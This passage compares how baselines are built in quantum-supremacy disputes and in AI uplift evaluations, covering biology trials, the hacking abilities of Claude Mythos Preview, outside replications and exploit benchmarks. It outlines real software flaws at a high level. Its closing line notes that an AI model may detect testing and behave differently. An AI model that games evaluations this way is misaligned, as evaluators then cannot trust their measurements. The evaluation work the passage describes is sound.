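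Google's two reasons for setting tensor networks aside didn't last either. The first was the enormous number of slices, which better contraction orders reduced. The second was that the amount of computation rose in proportion to the number of samples, which stopped being true once Pan and colleagues could reuse most of the work. Both improvements were in software. *Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2023) puts the speed-up over the algorithms in Google's paper at ten orders of magnitude.

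### The later experiments

Google predicted in 2019 that classical simulation would come to need less computation, but that larger quantum chips would continue to outperform it. The prediction has held so far, since nobody has simulated the later random-circuit experiments. Hangleiter does consider USTC's 56-qubit experiment from 2021 within reach of simulation. He would regard any method that cuts the computation by a larger factor than it cuts the fidelity as major progress.

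On 1 December 2026, Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues added a 78-qubit experiment in *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers*, which collected a million samples in 22 seconds. They used the same method to estimate how long the Frontier supercomputer, with unlimited memory, would need to simulate this experiment and its predecessors. Their estimate for the 2019 experiment is 11 days, which is 11,000 times as long as the 86.4 seconds that Zhao and colleagues needed. The main reason is that their formula counts the computation for each amplitude separately and doesn't account for reusing work.

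The 2019 case is the only one with a known answer, so it can serve as a rough check on the others. The last column below shows what would happen if rivals found the same 11,000-fold saving in every case.

| Experiment | Estimate on Frontier | Divided by 11,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 53 qubits | 11 days | 86 seconds |
| USTC, 60 qubits | 1.3 years | 1 hour |
| Quantinuum, 56 qubits | 57 years | 2 days |
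| Google, 67 qubits | 1,300 years | 6 weeks |
| IBM chip, 78 qubits | 2.7 million years | 250 years |
| USTC, 83 qubits | 170 million years | 15,000 years |
| Quantinuum, 98 qubits | 2 × 10^14 years | 18 billion years |

Nobody has shown that the saving applies to larger circuits. These need more memory, which makes real simulations slower than these estimates, but a new method could make them faster. Still, Google's 67-qubit experiment looks much less secure than the largest recent ones, even though all count as "unrefuted".

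### Rules for a baseline

Anyone quoting a baseline should say whether someone ran it or only estimated it. A run shows that the rival can do the task in the stated time. How far to trust an estimate depends on its assumptions. IBM's estimate of 2.55 days assumed that one known method would perform as expected, while Google's estimate of 10,000 years assumed that no better method existed, which is much harder to know.

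The rival should also get the same task and the same error allowance. With that allowance, the Sunway machine needs six days instead of nine years. Giving the rival an easier task can distort the comparison just as badly. Pan and Zhang's first simulation scored far higher than Sycamore, but only because it didn't have to produce independent samples, and the single-core simulation of 2020 used gates that were easier to simulate.

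An estimate of the computation a classical simulation requires needs a date and a record of how hard anyone looked for a better method. Sedrakyan and colleagues found that searching for a contraction order for a few minutes on one core gives an estimate 100 to 100,000 times higher than searching for five hours on 128 cores. A claimant who searches only briefly can therefore make a quantum computer look thousands of times better without saying anything false. Sedrakyan and colleagues describe their own figures as upper bounds and list the classical methods they left out. They report that a simulation storing every amplitude would take 1,200 years, not 2.7 million, if a machine had enough memory for it.

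It also helps if someone other than the claimant builds the rival baseline. Google's researchers wrote good simulators, but they had little reason to keep improving them once they had estimated that a classical supercomputer would need 10,000 years. IBM, as a competitor, had a strong reason to look for a faster method and had found one by the time Google's paper came out. Because a competitor may be too optimistic about its own method, an outsider does best to get an estimate from each side and treat the gap as the uncertainty.

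A quantum company benefits from comparison with a weak rival, but a developer that wants to release an AI model can benefit from a strong one, because the more people can do without the model, the less uplift it seems to provide. An evaluator checking the developer's claim of low uplift therefore has to make sure that the baseline isn't too high.

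## Measuring what an AI model adds to what people could already do

An attacker without the newest AI model still has search engines, textbooks, older models and free open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A well-funded attacker can also hire experts. A claim about uplift means little until the claimant says which of these resources they are comparing the model with.

Suppose three groups of amateurs try to take over a practice computer network. All of them have the internet, and the success rates are invented:

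| Extra help | Success rate | What Model X adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 25 points |
| A free open-weight model | 30% | Nothing |
| Model X | 30% | |

Attackers are six times as likely to succeed with Model X as with the internet alone, but no more likely than with the free model. The internet comparison measures how much AI has helped attackers overall, and the free-model comparison measures how much releasing Model X would add. A developer who wants to release Model X will prefer the free-model comparison, which is a reasonable one because withholding Model X wouldn't stop anybody.

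If developers make only that comparison, though, they can miss a gradual rise. Five releases that each score 5 points higher than the last will all look harmless, yet together they add 25 points. Comparing each release with a baseline fixed in the past, like the 2021 tools in OpenAI's policy or the 2023 models in Anthropic's, would reveal the total increase. An outsider should ask for both comparisons.

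Free models also improve quickly, so a comparison with them needs a date. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on tests of specific hacking skills as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Opus 4.6 therefore lost its advantage over free models on those tests within four months. AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

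### How an uplift trial works

Researchers measure uplift much as doctors test a drug, by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The research group Active Site ran the trial from June to August 2025.

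The participants should resemble the attackers people are worried about. Active Site was studying novices, so it recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

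The task was a safe stand-in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructor or written procedure. They also had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three steps. Each step had a numerical pass mark, such as the percentage of cells still alive. Two coordinators shuffled the samples from both groups together, so the staff who assessed them couldn't tell which came from people using AI. Active Site registered the trial in advance. It later cut the required virus yield to a fifth of the original figure, but did so before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group.

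The number of participants depends on the statistical power the researchers want, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish. About 75 people per group would give a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference.

Five of the 76 people in the internet group finished (6.6 percent), as did four of the 77 in the AI group (5.2 percent).

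### What that null result rules out

Hong and colleagues found no significant difference, but the models may still have had an effect. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent. It had a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17 percent.

The result is much stronger evidence against a very large effect. In a companion study, subject experts and forecasters with good track records predicted, before seeing the results, that 27 percent of the AI group would finish. If that had been the true rate, only about one in a million such trials would have had four or fewer successes among 77 people. Four successes are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

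The researchers also found signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The share of people who reached each intermediate stage was also higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

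The null result applies only to novices who use mid-2025 models as these participants did. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photo to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Yet OpenAI's o3, one of the models available, had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). A high score on expert questions evidently didn't lead to success in the laboratory. On the other hand, Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

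The trial also doesn't measure how much LLMs help trained biologists. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that uplift to experts matters more and will come first. That seems right for the most severe harms, but there are far more novices than experts, so even a small gain for novices could matter.

Evaluators still have to translate a measured uplift into a risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of this trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it gives some idea of how large an uplift would be alarming.

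### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, partly because of smaller trials that measured planning. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which covers seven AI companies, lists a trial of this type only for Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

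Anthropic reported that people using Opus 4 scored much higher and had far fewer critical failures than the control group. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the model also did significantly better than earlier models.

These results don't contradict Active Site's, because people can write a better plan with a model's help and still fail to keep cells alive. But a large gain in planning made it harder for Anthropic to rule out serious help.

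A later trial shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, Anthropic describes giving biologists with PhD-level training 16 hours of working time each to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each procedure for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin it, and counted how many it contained.

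| Help available | People | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6 | About 11.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

The text of Anthropic's report doesn't give the internet-only average. The figure here comes from a secondary source, jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, and is best treated as approximate.

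Mythos Preview cut failures by more than half compared with the internet, but by only 1.3 failures compared with Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 led to 1.0 fewer failures than its successor, perhaps because its users could spread their work over four days instead of three, or perhaps by chance. Differences of about one failure between models may therefore mean little in groups this small.

Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 failures notable, and Mythos Preview didn't meet that threshold. In a third trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic attack, and graders judged both the plans and how much the model had helped. Anthropic describes no control group for this trial, so the "uplift" was based on expert opinion. By June 2026 Anthropic had concluded that a later model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

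### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview and software flaws

Mythos Preview attracted far more attention for hacking than for biology. Anthropic didn't release it to the public, but offered it to selected companies and open-source projects so they could fix their software first. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and write exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack.

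The researchers put a program and its source code in a sealed environment and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability. The model could run the program to test its guesses. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked most promising. A final copy discarded trivial findings.

Two flaws became the focus of the debate that followed:

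- **OpenBSD**, an operating system known for its security, had a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine over the internet. The software tracks its place in a stream of data with numbers that eventually wrap around, like a car's odometer. An attacker can choose a number so far away that the software treats it as both before and after the current position.
- **FreeBSD**, another operating system, had a 17-year-old flaw in its file-sharing server, which copies up to 400 bytes of an incoming message into a space with room for 96. Mythos Preview found it and wrote an exploit that takes full control of the server, with no human help after the initial request.

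The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A rival's cost for one successful run should therefore be compared with the $20,000.

Anthropic also claimed to have found thousands of other serious flaws. Over 99 percent of the flaws it had found were not yet patched, so it withheld the details and published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which will let others check later that it already had those reports. The claim that the flaws are serious is partly an extrapolation from 198 reports reviewed by outside contractors, who agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of cases.

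The age of a flaw is a weak baseline. It shows that nobody had reported the flaw, but not how hard anyone had looked for it, and the same is true of an "unrefuted" quantum claim. Carlini and colleagues made a better comparison using known flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the experiment was repeated. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, so the company was mainly claiming that Mythos Preview was much better at exploitation.

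### What the AI Security Institute measured

AISI tested the model separately, on practice systems. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

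Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version completed the same network in six of ten attempts in May. It also completed a second network in three of ten attempts, which the April version had never done.

AISI's test networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against strong defences. This finding supports a substantial part of Anthropic's claim, though the tests don't show how many unknown flaws the model can find in real software.

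### Could cheaper models find the same flaws?

Within days, outsiders were reporting that ordinary models could find the OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws too. The most widely quoted was Fort, the founder of AISLE, a company that uses AI to find software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models the faulty FreeBSD function (a short section of the program), and all eight spotted the problem. One of them costs 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments).

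Fort acknowledges that this is easier than what Mythos Preview did. Someone had already picked the right function out of a huge codebase, and the prompts often contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider numbers wrapping around. That hint reveals much of the OpenBSD answer, yet only one of the eight models worked out the whole flaw.

The perfect score on FreeBSD also doesn't show that the models can tell flawed code from sound code. After a critic raised this issue, Fort gave seven of the models the repaired function, and they still reported a flaw in 13 of 19 runs. A model that flags almost everything will catch the real flaws, but it is useless for searching. Repaired code probably causes more false alarms than ordinary code because it looks so much like the flawed version. But even at a tenth of that rate, a codebase with 10,000 sound functions would produce about 700 false alarms.

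Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much showing a model the right function helps it find a flaw. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave the same models either the faulty function alone or the whole file containing it, with eight attempts per model for each. The three leading closed models it tested identified the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 attempts when they saw only the function, but put the right function first in two of 24 when they saw the whole file.

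That comparison probably makes the ordinary models look too weak. Semgrep used one short, naive prompt, while Anthropic's agents could run the software and had far more attempts. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a better method, in which each model first divided a file into chunks and a separate agent then examined each chunk, looking at other files when needed. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts with this method, but in none of eight attempts in Semgrep's whole-file test. A better procedure greatly improved the results of an unchanged model, as better contraction orders did for classical computers in the Sycamore dispute.

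| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The faulty function, often with hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full |
| Semgrep, three closed models | The faulty function | 24 of 24 attempts | 14 of 24, at least two of three parts |
| Semgrep, three closed models | The whole file | 2 of 24 attempts | 0 of 24 |
| Vidoc Security, two closed models | The whole file, divided into chunks | 6 of 6 attempts | 3 of 6, all by Opus 4.6 |
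| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | The whole codebase | Found, with a working exploit | Found in a search of 1,000 runs |

Vidoc Security still told the models which file to examine. Its scans cost less than $30 a file, so searching 500 files would cost less than $15,000, which a serious attacker could afford. But Vidoc Security doesn't report how many false alarms its method would raise in files without a known flaw. It also got only partial results on two of Anthropic's other examples.

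The fairest test of a rival is whether it can find unknown flaws, because nobody can point it to the answer. Niels Provos, who added the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998, describes such a test in APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026). Provos first found the OpenBSD flaw again with Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper Anthropic model, and confirmed it using Opus 4.6 and some manual steering. After improving the procedure, Provos used publicly available models to find previously unknown flaws in four widely used open-source projects. GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, found one that was 18 years old. An investigation cost between $30 and $150.

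Mythos and AISLE can also be compared almost directly on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to Fort, Mythos found one minor flaw in curl's code and raised four false alarms, and AISLE then found six flaws that Mythos had missed. This is a single project, and the account comes from Fort, AISLE's founder, who had already found flaws in curl before Mythos existed.

All of this is good evidence that cheaper models can find serious old flaws when used within a good procedure. It doesn't show that they find as many as Mythos Preview for the same money. To test that, someone would have to give both the same unfamiliar codebases, tools and budget, with no hints, and count false alarms as well as real flaws.

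Almost everyone in this dispute has something to gain. AISLE argues that the system around a model matters more than the model, and sells such a system. Vidoc Security's article ends by recommending Vidoc's product, and Semgrep found that its own kind of pre-filtering works best. Provos promotes a free tool he wrote. Anthropic benefits if customers and governments think its model is uniquely powerful. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, called the launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. These interests help explain which baseline each side chose, but they don't make the results false.

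### Exploits are a different comparison

None of these replications reproduced the full FreeBSD exploit. Fort asked the small models how they would fit an attack of more than 1,000 bytes into the 304 available. Several suggested plausible approaches, but nobody tried them. Vidoc Security didn't attempt the exploit. Provos needed a stronger model and human guidance to assess how dangerous GLM's discovery was, and the stronger model refused to finish building an attack.

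Two benchmarks led by university researchers allow a fairer comparison of this skill, because every model starts with the same known flaw and only has to exploit it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's account of the results. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, Mythos Preview took full control of the engine in 21 cases. No other model did so with the same tools, although one did it twice with its developer's private tools. On ExploitGym's 898 flaws, with two hours allowed for each, Mythos Preview succeeded at 157 and Opus 4.6 at 15. Anthropic ran its own models in both tests, and ExploitBench's creators checked the results.

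So the outside results substantially weaken any claim that only Mythos Preview could find such flaws, but they hardly affect the claim that it was much better at exploiting them. That advantage is relative to the models of spring 2026. Cheng and colleagues expected equally capable models to become widely available within 6 to 12 months, between November 2026 and May 2027.

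## Checking results that are too hard to compute directly

A working exploit is easy to verify, because the attacker either controls the server or doesn't. The output of a quantum computer running a random circuit is harder to check, because it is only a long list of strings of 0s and 1s that look random. To tell whether the strings came from the right circuit, you have to calculate how likely that circuit was to produce each one. Those claiming quantum advantage say that no classical computer can do this calculation for the largest circuits.

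### How the score works

The cross-entropy score (XEB) is

> F = 2^n × E[p(x)] − 1

where n is the number of qubits, p(x) is the probability that an error-free circuit would return string x, and E means the average over the strings the device actually returned.

Suppose an error-free two-qubit circuit returns 00 with probability 2/3, returns 01 and 10 with probability 1/6 each, and never returns 11. The table shows typical results from 24 runs.

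| Sampler | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Average p(x) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect device | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 × 0.5 − 1 = 1 |
| Device that works half the time | 11 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Coin flips | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.25 | 0 |

Large random circuits behave much the same way. A perfect device returns strings that are on average twice as likely as a typical string, so it scores 1. Google's 2019 chip scored about 0.002, meaning its strings were on average only 0.2 percent more likely than a typical one.

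Detecting such a small excess takes many samples. The standard error of the score is about 1/√N for N samples, so it takes about 6 million samples for a score of 0.2 percent to be five standard errors above zero. Arute and colleagues collected 30 million, 3 million from each of ten circuits, and estimated a score of 0.224 percent, with an uncertainty of 0.021 percentage points that included drift in the chip's performance. The result was about six standard errors above the threshold they had set of 0.1 percent, a fidelity at which they thought classical sampling would take 5,000 years.

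Sycamore took less than two hours to produce those samples, but scoring them requires the exact probability p(x) of every string. Because the chip is noisy, a classical program can imitate it while skipping 99.8 percent of the work, as the Sycamore simulations did, but noise doesn't reduce the work of computing exact probabilities. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Verifying quantum supremacy experiments with multiple amplitude tensor network contraction* that checking three million strings takes 1,500 times as much computation as imitating a million noisy ones.

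### Stand-ins for the full calculation

In 2019, Google couldn't directly check how well its quantum chip ran the hardest circuits, so it ran easier ones on the same chip and argued that the chip performed about as well on the hard ones.

Some of the easier circuits just had fewer qubits. Google ran 14-cycle circuits on 12 or more qubits and computed scores directly for some circuits of up to 43 qubits. The scores fell steadily as qubits were added, so Google could extend the trend to 53 qubits.

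Other test circuits used all 53 qubits but fewer gates. In the full 20-cycle circuits, 35 two-qubit gates connect the two halves of the chip. "Patch" circuits leave out all 35, so each half can be scored separately and the two scores multiplied. "Elided" circuits leave out only 22, so the halves stay entangled but the score can still be computed. On circuits small enough to score in full, the elided versions scored on average 1.01 times as high as the full versions, with a spread of 5 percent. The published score of 0.224 percent comes from elided circuits.

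Google also predicted the score from the chip's components. Kalai, Shoham and Voelkmann (2025), in *Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments*, give the average error rates as 0.16 percent for single-qubit gates, 0.62 percent for two-qubit gates and 3.8 percent for measurements. If errors strike independently, the chance that a 20-cycle run has none is

> 0.9984^1113 × 0.9938^430 × 0.962^53 ≈ 0.0015

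or 0.15 percent. An approximation that Google's team suggested, which counts single-qubit errors only where they accompany a two-qubit gate, gives 0.23 percent. Google's published predictions used a separate error rate for each component, and the team reported that they came within 10 to 20 percent of the measured scores.

Quantinuum, which builds trapped-ion computers, estimates fidelity with a method that needs hardly any classical computing. *The computational power of random quantum circuits in arbitrary geometries* (2024) describes how the device runs half the layers of a circuit and then undoes them in reverse order. A perfect machine would always return to its starting string, so the share of runs that do is an estimate of the fidelity. For circuits of up to 40 qubits, the team also computed XEB directly as a second estimate. *Helios* (2025) extends the method to 98 qubits, with 1,000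 to 2,500 runs at each depth, and reports an error rate consistent with tests of the individual components.

A machine that did nothing would pass a forward-and-back run perfectly. A gate that always turns a qubit slightly too far could also cancel its own error on the way back. Quantinuum's team randomises the gates to prevent such cancellation and measures the gates' errors separately.

Google predicted the 0.1 percent fidelity of its 67-qubit run from component error rates. *Phase Transitions in Random Circuit Sampling* (2023) reports that the team tested the prediction method on patch circuits and with forward-and-back runs. The team also collected 70 million strings from one circuit. If anyone manages to score them, a result of 0.001, as predicted, would be about eight standard errors above zero.

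### When the score stops tracking fidelity

XEB is only a stand-in for fidelity, and the two can differ. Suppose the two halves of a chip never interact, and each has a 10 percent chance of finishing without an error. The whole state is right only when both halves are, so the fidelity is about 1 percent. But XEB also rises when only one half is right, so it comes to 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01, or 0.21, which is 21 times the fidelity.

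Gates between the halves remove this extra credit, because an error in one half soon spreads to the other. In a simplified model that Google's team used, each connecting gate cuts the extra credit to a quarter. After five such gates, the 0.2 shrinks to 0.0002 and the score is again almost entirely fidelity.

XEB is a reliable estimate of fidelity if entanglement spreads faster than noise builds up. *A sharp phase transition in linear cross-entropy benchmarking* (Ware, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) found that it becomes unreliable abruptly, at a critical number of errors per layer (the error rate per qubit times the number of qubits). Below that number, XEB and fidelity fall at the same rate as a circuit gets deeper. Above it, XEB falls more slowly, so it overestimates fidelity by a factor that grows exponentially with depth. The classical programs that reach high scores with almost no fidelity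 exploit this gap.

The critical number of errors per cycle depends on the chip's layout and on how strongly its gates entangle qubits. Google's team calculated that it is at least 0.47 for circuits like its own, and reported that the 67- and 70-qubit runs were well below that. Hangleiter puts the 2019 experiment right at the boundary, although its published error rates imply only about 0.2 errors per cycle. The theory also assumes that errors are local and don't depend much on the circuit, and experimenters have to test those assumptions separately. An outsider who is given only an XEB score should also ask for the number of errors per cycle.

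### The 2019 score, computed later

Google had published its strings, so others could score them once classical methods improved. Kalachev, Panteleev and Yung computed exact scores for the circuits with 12, 14 and 16 cycles in *Multi-Tensor Contraction for XEB Verification of Quantum Circuits* (2021). Google's estimates were off by about 4 percent.

Liu and colleagues then scored three million strings from the 20-cycle experiment. The calculation took 8.5 days on 107,520 processors of China's Sunway supercomputer and cost about 1.5 million yuan. The score was 0.191 plus or minus 0.058 percent, which agrees with Google's estimate of 0.224 percent.

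With so few strings, this check is imprecise. The true score could be between about 0.08 and 0.30 percent, so the calculation would probably have revealed an estimate several times too high, but not one 20 percent too high. The agreement is still more convincing because nobody could compute this score in 2019, so nobody could have tuned the chip or selected the data to produce the agreement.

### Is indirect evidence enough?

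Hangleiter admits that claims of quantum advantage rest on "a proxy of a proxy" of the fidelity, but argues that experimental physics normally works this way. Estimates from small circuits, simplified circuits and error models all give about the same answer. Hangleiter compares them to lines that cross at one point, since their agreement would be a strange coincidence if the answer were wrong.

Hangleiter also compares the experiments to early Bell tests, which measure correlations between entangled particles. Quantum mechanics predicts stronger correlations than the particles could show if each carried its own properties and nothing passed between them. The tests of the 1980s found the stronger correlations but left loopholes, so a contrived theory could still explain the data. Later experiments closed the loopholes, and Hangleiter doubts that anyone would now say the early ones failed.

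The comparison assumes that nobody is trying to deceive the experimenter. That assumption is reasonable when studying nature but less so when dealing with a company that sells computer time, and Hangleiter accepts that a cryptographer would want stronger evidence than a physicist would.

Lanes and colleagues, who call the sampling claims unsubstantiated, argue that cases easy enough to check may lack whatever causes errors in the hard ones. They require rigorous error bars, which can come from error correction or from error checks that let experimenters discard bad runs. IBM's 2026 sampling experiment, which had a certified fidelity, used such checks. Meeting this standard reduces how much has to be taken on trust, but Lanes and colleagues acknowledge that even proven error bars depend on assumptions about the device, such as an accurate model of its noise, which also need testing.

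Hagar argues in *The Quantum Advantage Bind* that checking a quantum computer's answer on a classical computer removes the advantage, because the classical computer has then produced the answer too, while an answer that no classical computer can check remains unverified. Experimenters get around this by measuring error rates where checking is possible and assuming that the same rates hold where it isn't. In Google's Quantum Echoes experiment, for example, Hagar points out that the team checked its values against exact answers only up to 40 qubits but claimed the advantage at 65. Hagar would accept an answer that can be confirmed by using it, such as the factors of a large number, which anyone can multiply together.

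A classical computer may be able to check a quantum computer's output even if it can't produce equivalent output as quickly. At the end of 2022, a supercomputer could check the Sycamore chip's three million strings in 8.5 days, while the chip had needed about ten minutes to produce them. The fastest published classical imitation of a million samples, from 2021, took 15 hours. So for a time, the result could be checked but not matched in speed. Such a check isn't practical for experiments that would take a classical computer thousands of years, as most of the recent claimants say theirs would.

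The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied to Hagar in July 2026 in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*. He agrees that checking the samples directly seems as hard as faking them, and calls this the main drawback of the sampling experiments. But he thinks the experiments, especially Quantinuum's, which have far less noise than Google's, clearly beat existing classical computers. He also lists newer experiments whose answers may be easier to verify, including Quantum Echoes and simulations of electrons on a two-dimensional lattice.

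In the comments, Aaronson asked whether the measurable XEB signal showed that the experiments had too little noise for a recent classical algorithm to simulate them. Hagar answered that the signal at full scale is itself an extrapolation, so using it this way is circular. Aaronson replied that well-tested physics can justify confidence before a direct experiment, and that it would be shocking if large quantum computers turned out to be impossible.

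Hagar is right that an extrapolated score can't show that the extrapolation is valid. But running a circuit forward and then back is a measurement at full size, and Google's 2019 result, the only sampling claim of this kind that others have since checked directly, held up. How much to trust the other claims depends on how far they extrapolate. Quantinuum reports fidelities of around 10 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for Google's later runs, so an unnoticed error would have to be much larger to account for Quantinuum's whole signal.

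### The audit of Google's data

Gil Kalai, Yosef Rinott and Tomer Shoham carried out the most detailed outside check of the 2019 evidence, starting a few months after Google's paper came out. *Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2022) describes how they requested data, repeated the classical calculations they could afford (spending at most $2,000 on cloud computing) and ran "sanity tests". Kalai had predicted that noisy quantum computers could not achieve supremacy, and the group disclosed that this may have biased his assessment.

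*Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* finds Google's statistical framework sound but criticizes the data and the error model. Google modelled its output as a mixture of correct strings and uniformly random ones, but the actual strings don't fit that model well. XEB can miss this mismatch because it depends only on the average of p(x), not on which strings appear.

The auditors were also suspicious of how accurately Google's component formula predicted fidelity. Google explained that it knew each error rate to within about 20 percent, and that its estimates were as likely to be too high as too low, so most of the mistakes would cancel. For a 53-qubit, 14-cycle circuit, Google's formula puts the resulting error in the prediction at about 8.6 percent. But if every estimated error rate were 20 percent too low, the mistakes would add up, and the predicted fidelity would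 be nearly three times the true value. The close agreement therefore depends on the mistakes being independent, which the auditors find implausible in a device where components disturb one another.

Kalai and colleagues asked Google for the individual two-qubit error rates in 2019. Google said several times that it would try to provide them but never did, so they read the values off a figure in the 2019 paper. With those values, they couldn't reproduce Google's predictions. Google had told them that the predictions allowed for small drifts in the error rates, but the gaps were substantial. They also found that for some patch circuits, the combined score was within 10 percent of the prediction while the individual patches were off by as much as 40 to 50 percent, in opposite directions.

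These findings weaken the error model as a separate line of evidence, but they weaken the score less, since Liu and colleagues computed it without using the error model. Google chose the random gates before it calibrated the chip, and used the same ones in every circuit. The auditors' main practical recommendation is to calibrate first, then draw new random circuits, ideally without the calibration team knowing them in advance, and then run the experiment. They also want the raw calibration data published.

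An error model can also fit small circuits and fail on large ones. For its 2024 experiment, USTC added two more sources of error to Google's formula. According to Kalai and colleagues, the new model's predictions were 80 to 100 percent of the measured score for 31-qubit circuits, but only 50 to 70 percent for 83-qubit ones. The chip did better than predicted, but a model with errors that large could as easily overestimate the score. Part of the gap may arise because Kalai and colleagues had only average values for one of the added errors.

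### AI benchmarks as stand-ins for harm

Evaluators of AI models also rely on proxies, but for a different reason. They can't let real harm happen just to measure it, so they use several kinds of tests, each of which leaves something out.

| Kind of test | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | OpenAI's o3 beating 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting | Whether anyone can carry out the advice |
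| Agent tasks | AISI's 32-step attack on a practice network | Defenders, and any penalty for setting off alarms |
| Trials with people | Active Site's virus-building study | Obtaining the materials and a laboratory |
| Field use | Mythos Preview finding unknown flaws in OpenBSD and FreeBSD | Whether attackers could turn such flaws into large-scale damage |

Tests further down the table measure something closer to the actual harm but cost more, so developers tend to have many exam scores and few trial results. The virus-building study showed that a high exam score doesn't necessarily lead to success in the laboratory.

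Using a hacking tool on a real system can meet Hagar's standard of an answer that proves itself. If a model writes an exploit that takes over an ordinary, up-to-date server in a laboratory, evaluators don't need a benchmark to show that the model has this ability. Biology has no safe equivalent, and in neither field can such a demonstration prove that a model *lacks* an ability. Evaluators depend most on proxies in these two cases.

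Quantum researchers have a theory of how cross-entropy benchmarking (XEB) scores relate to fidelity, and they can calculate roughly where the relationship stops holding. No comparable theory connects an AI model's benchmark score to the harm expected from the model. An AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem that doesn't arise with qubits.

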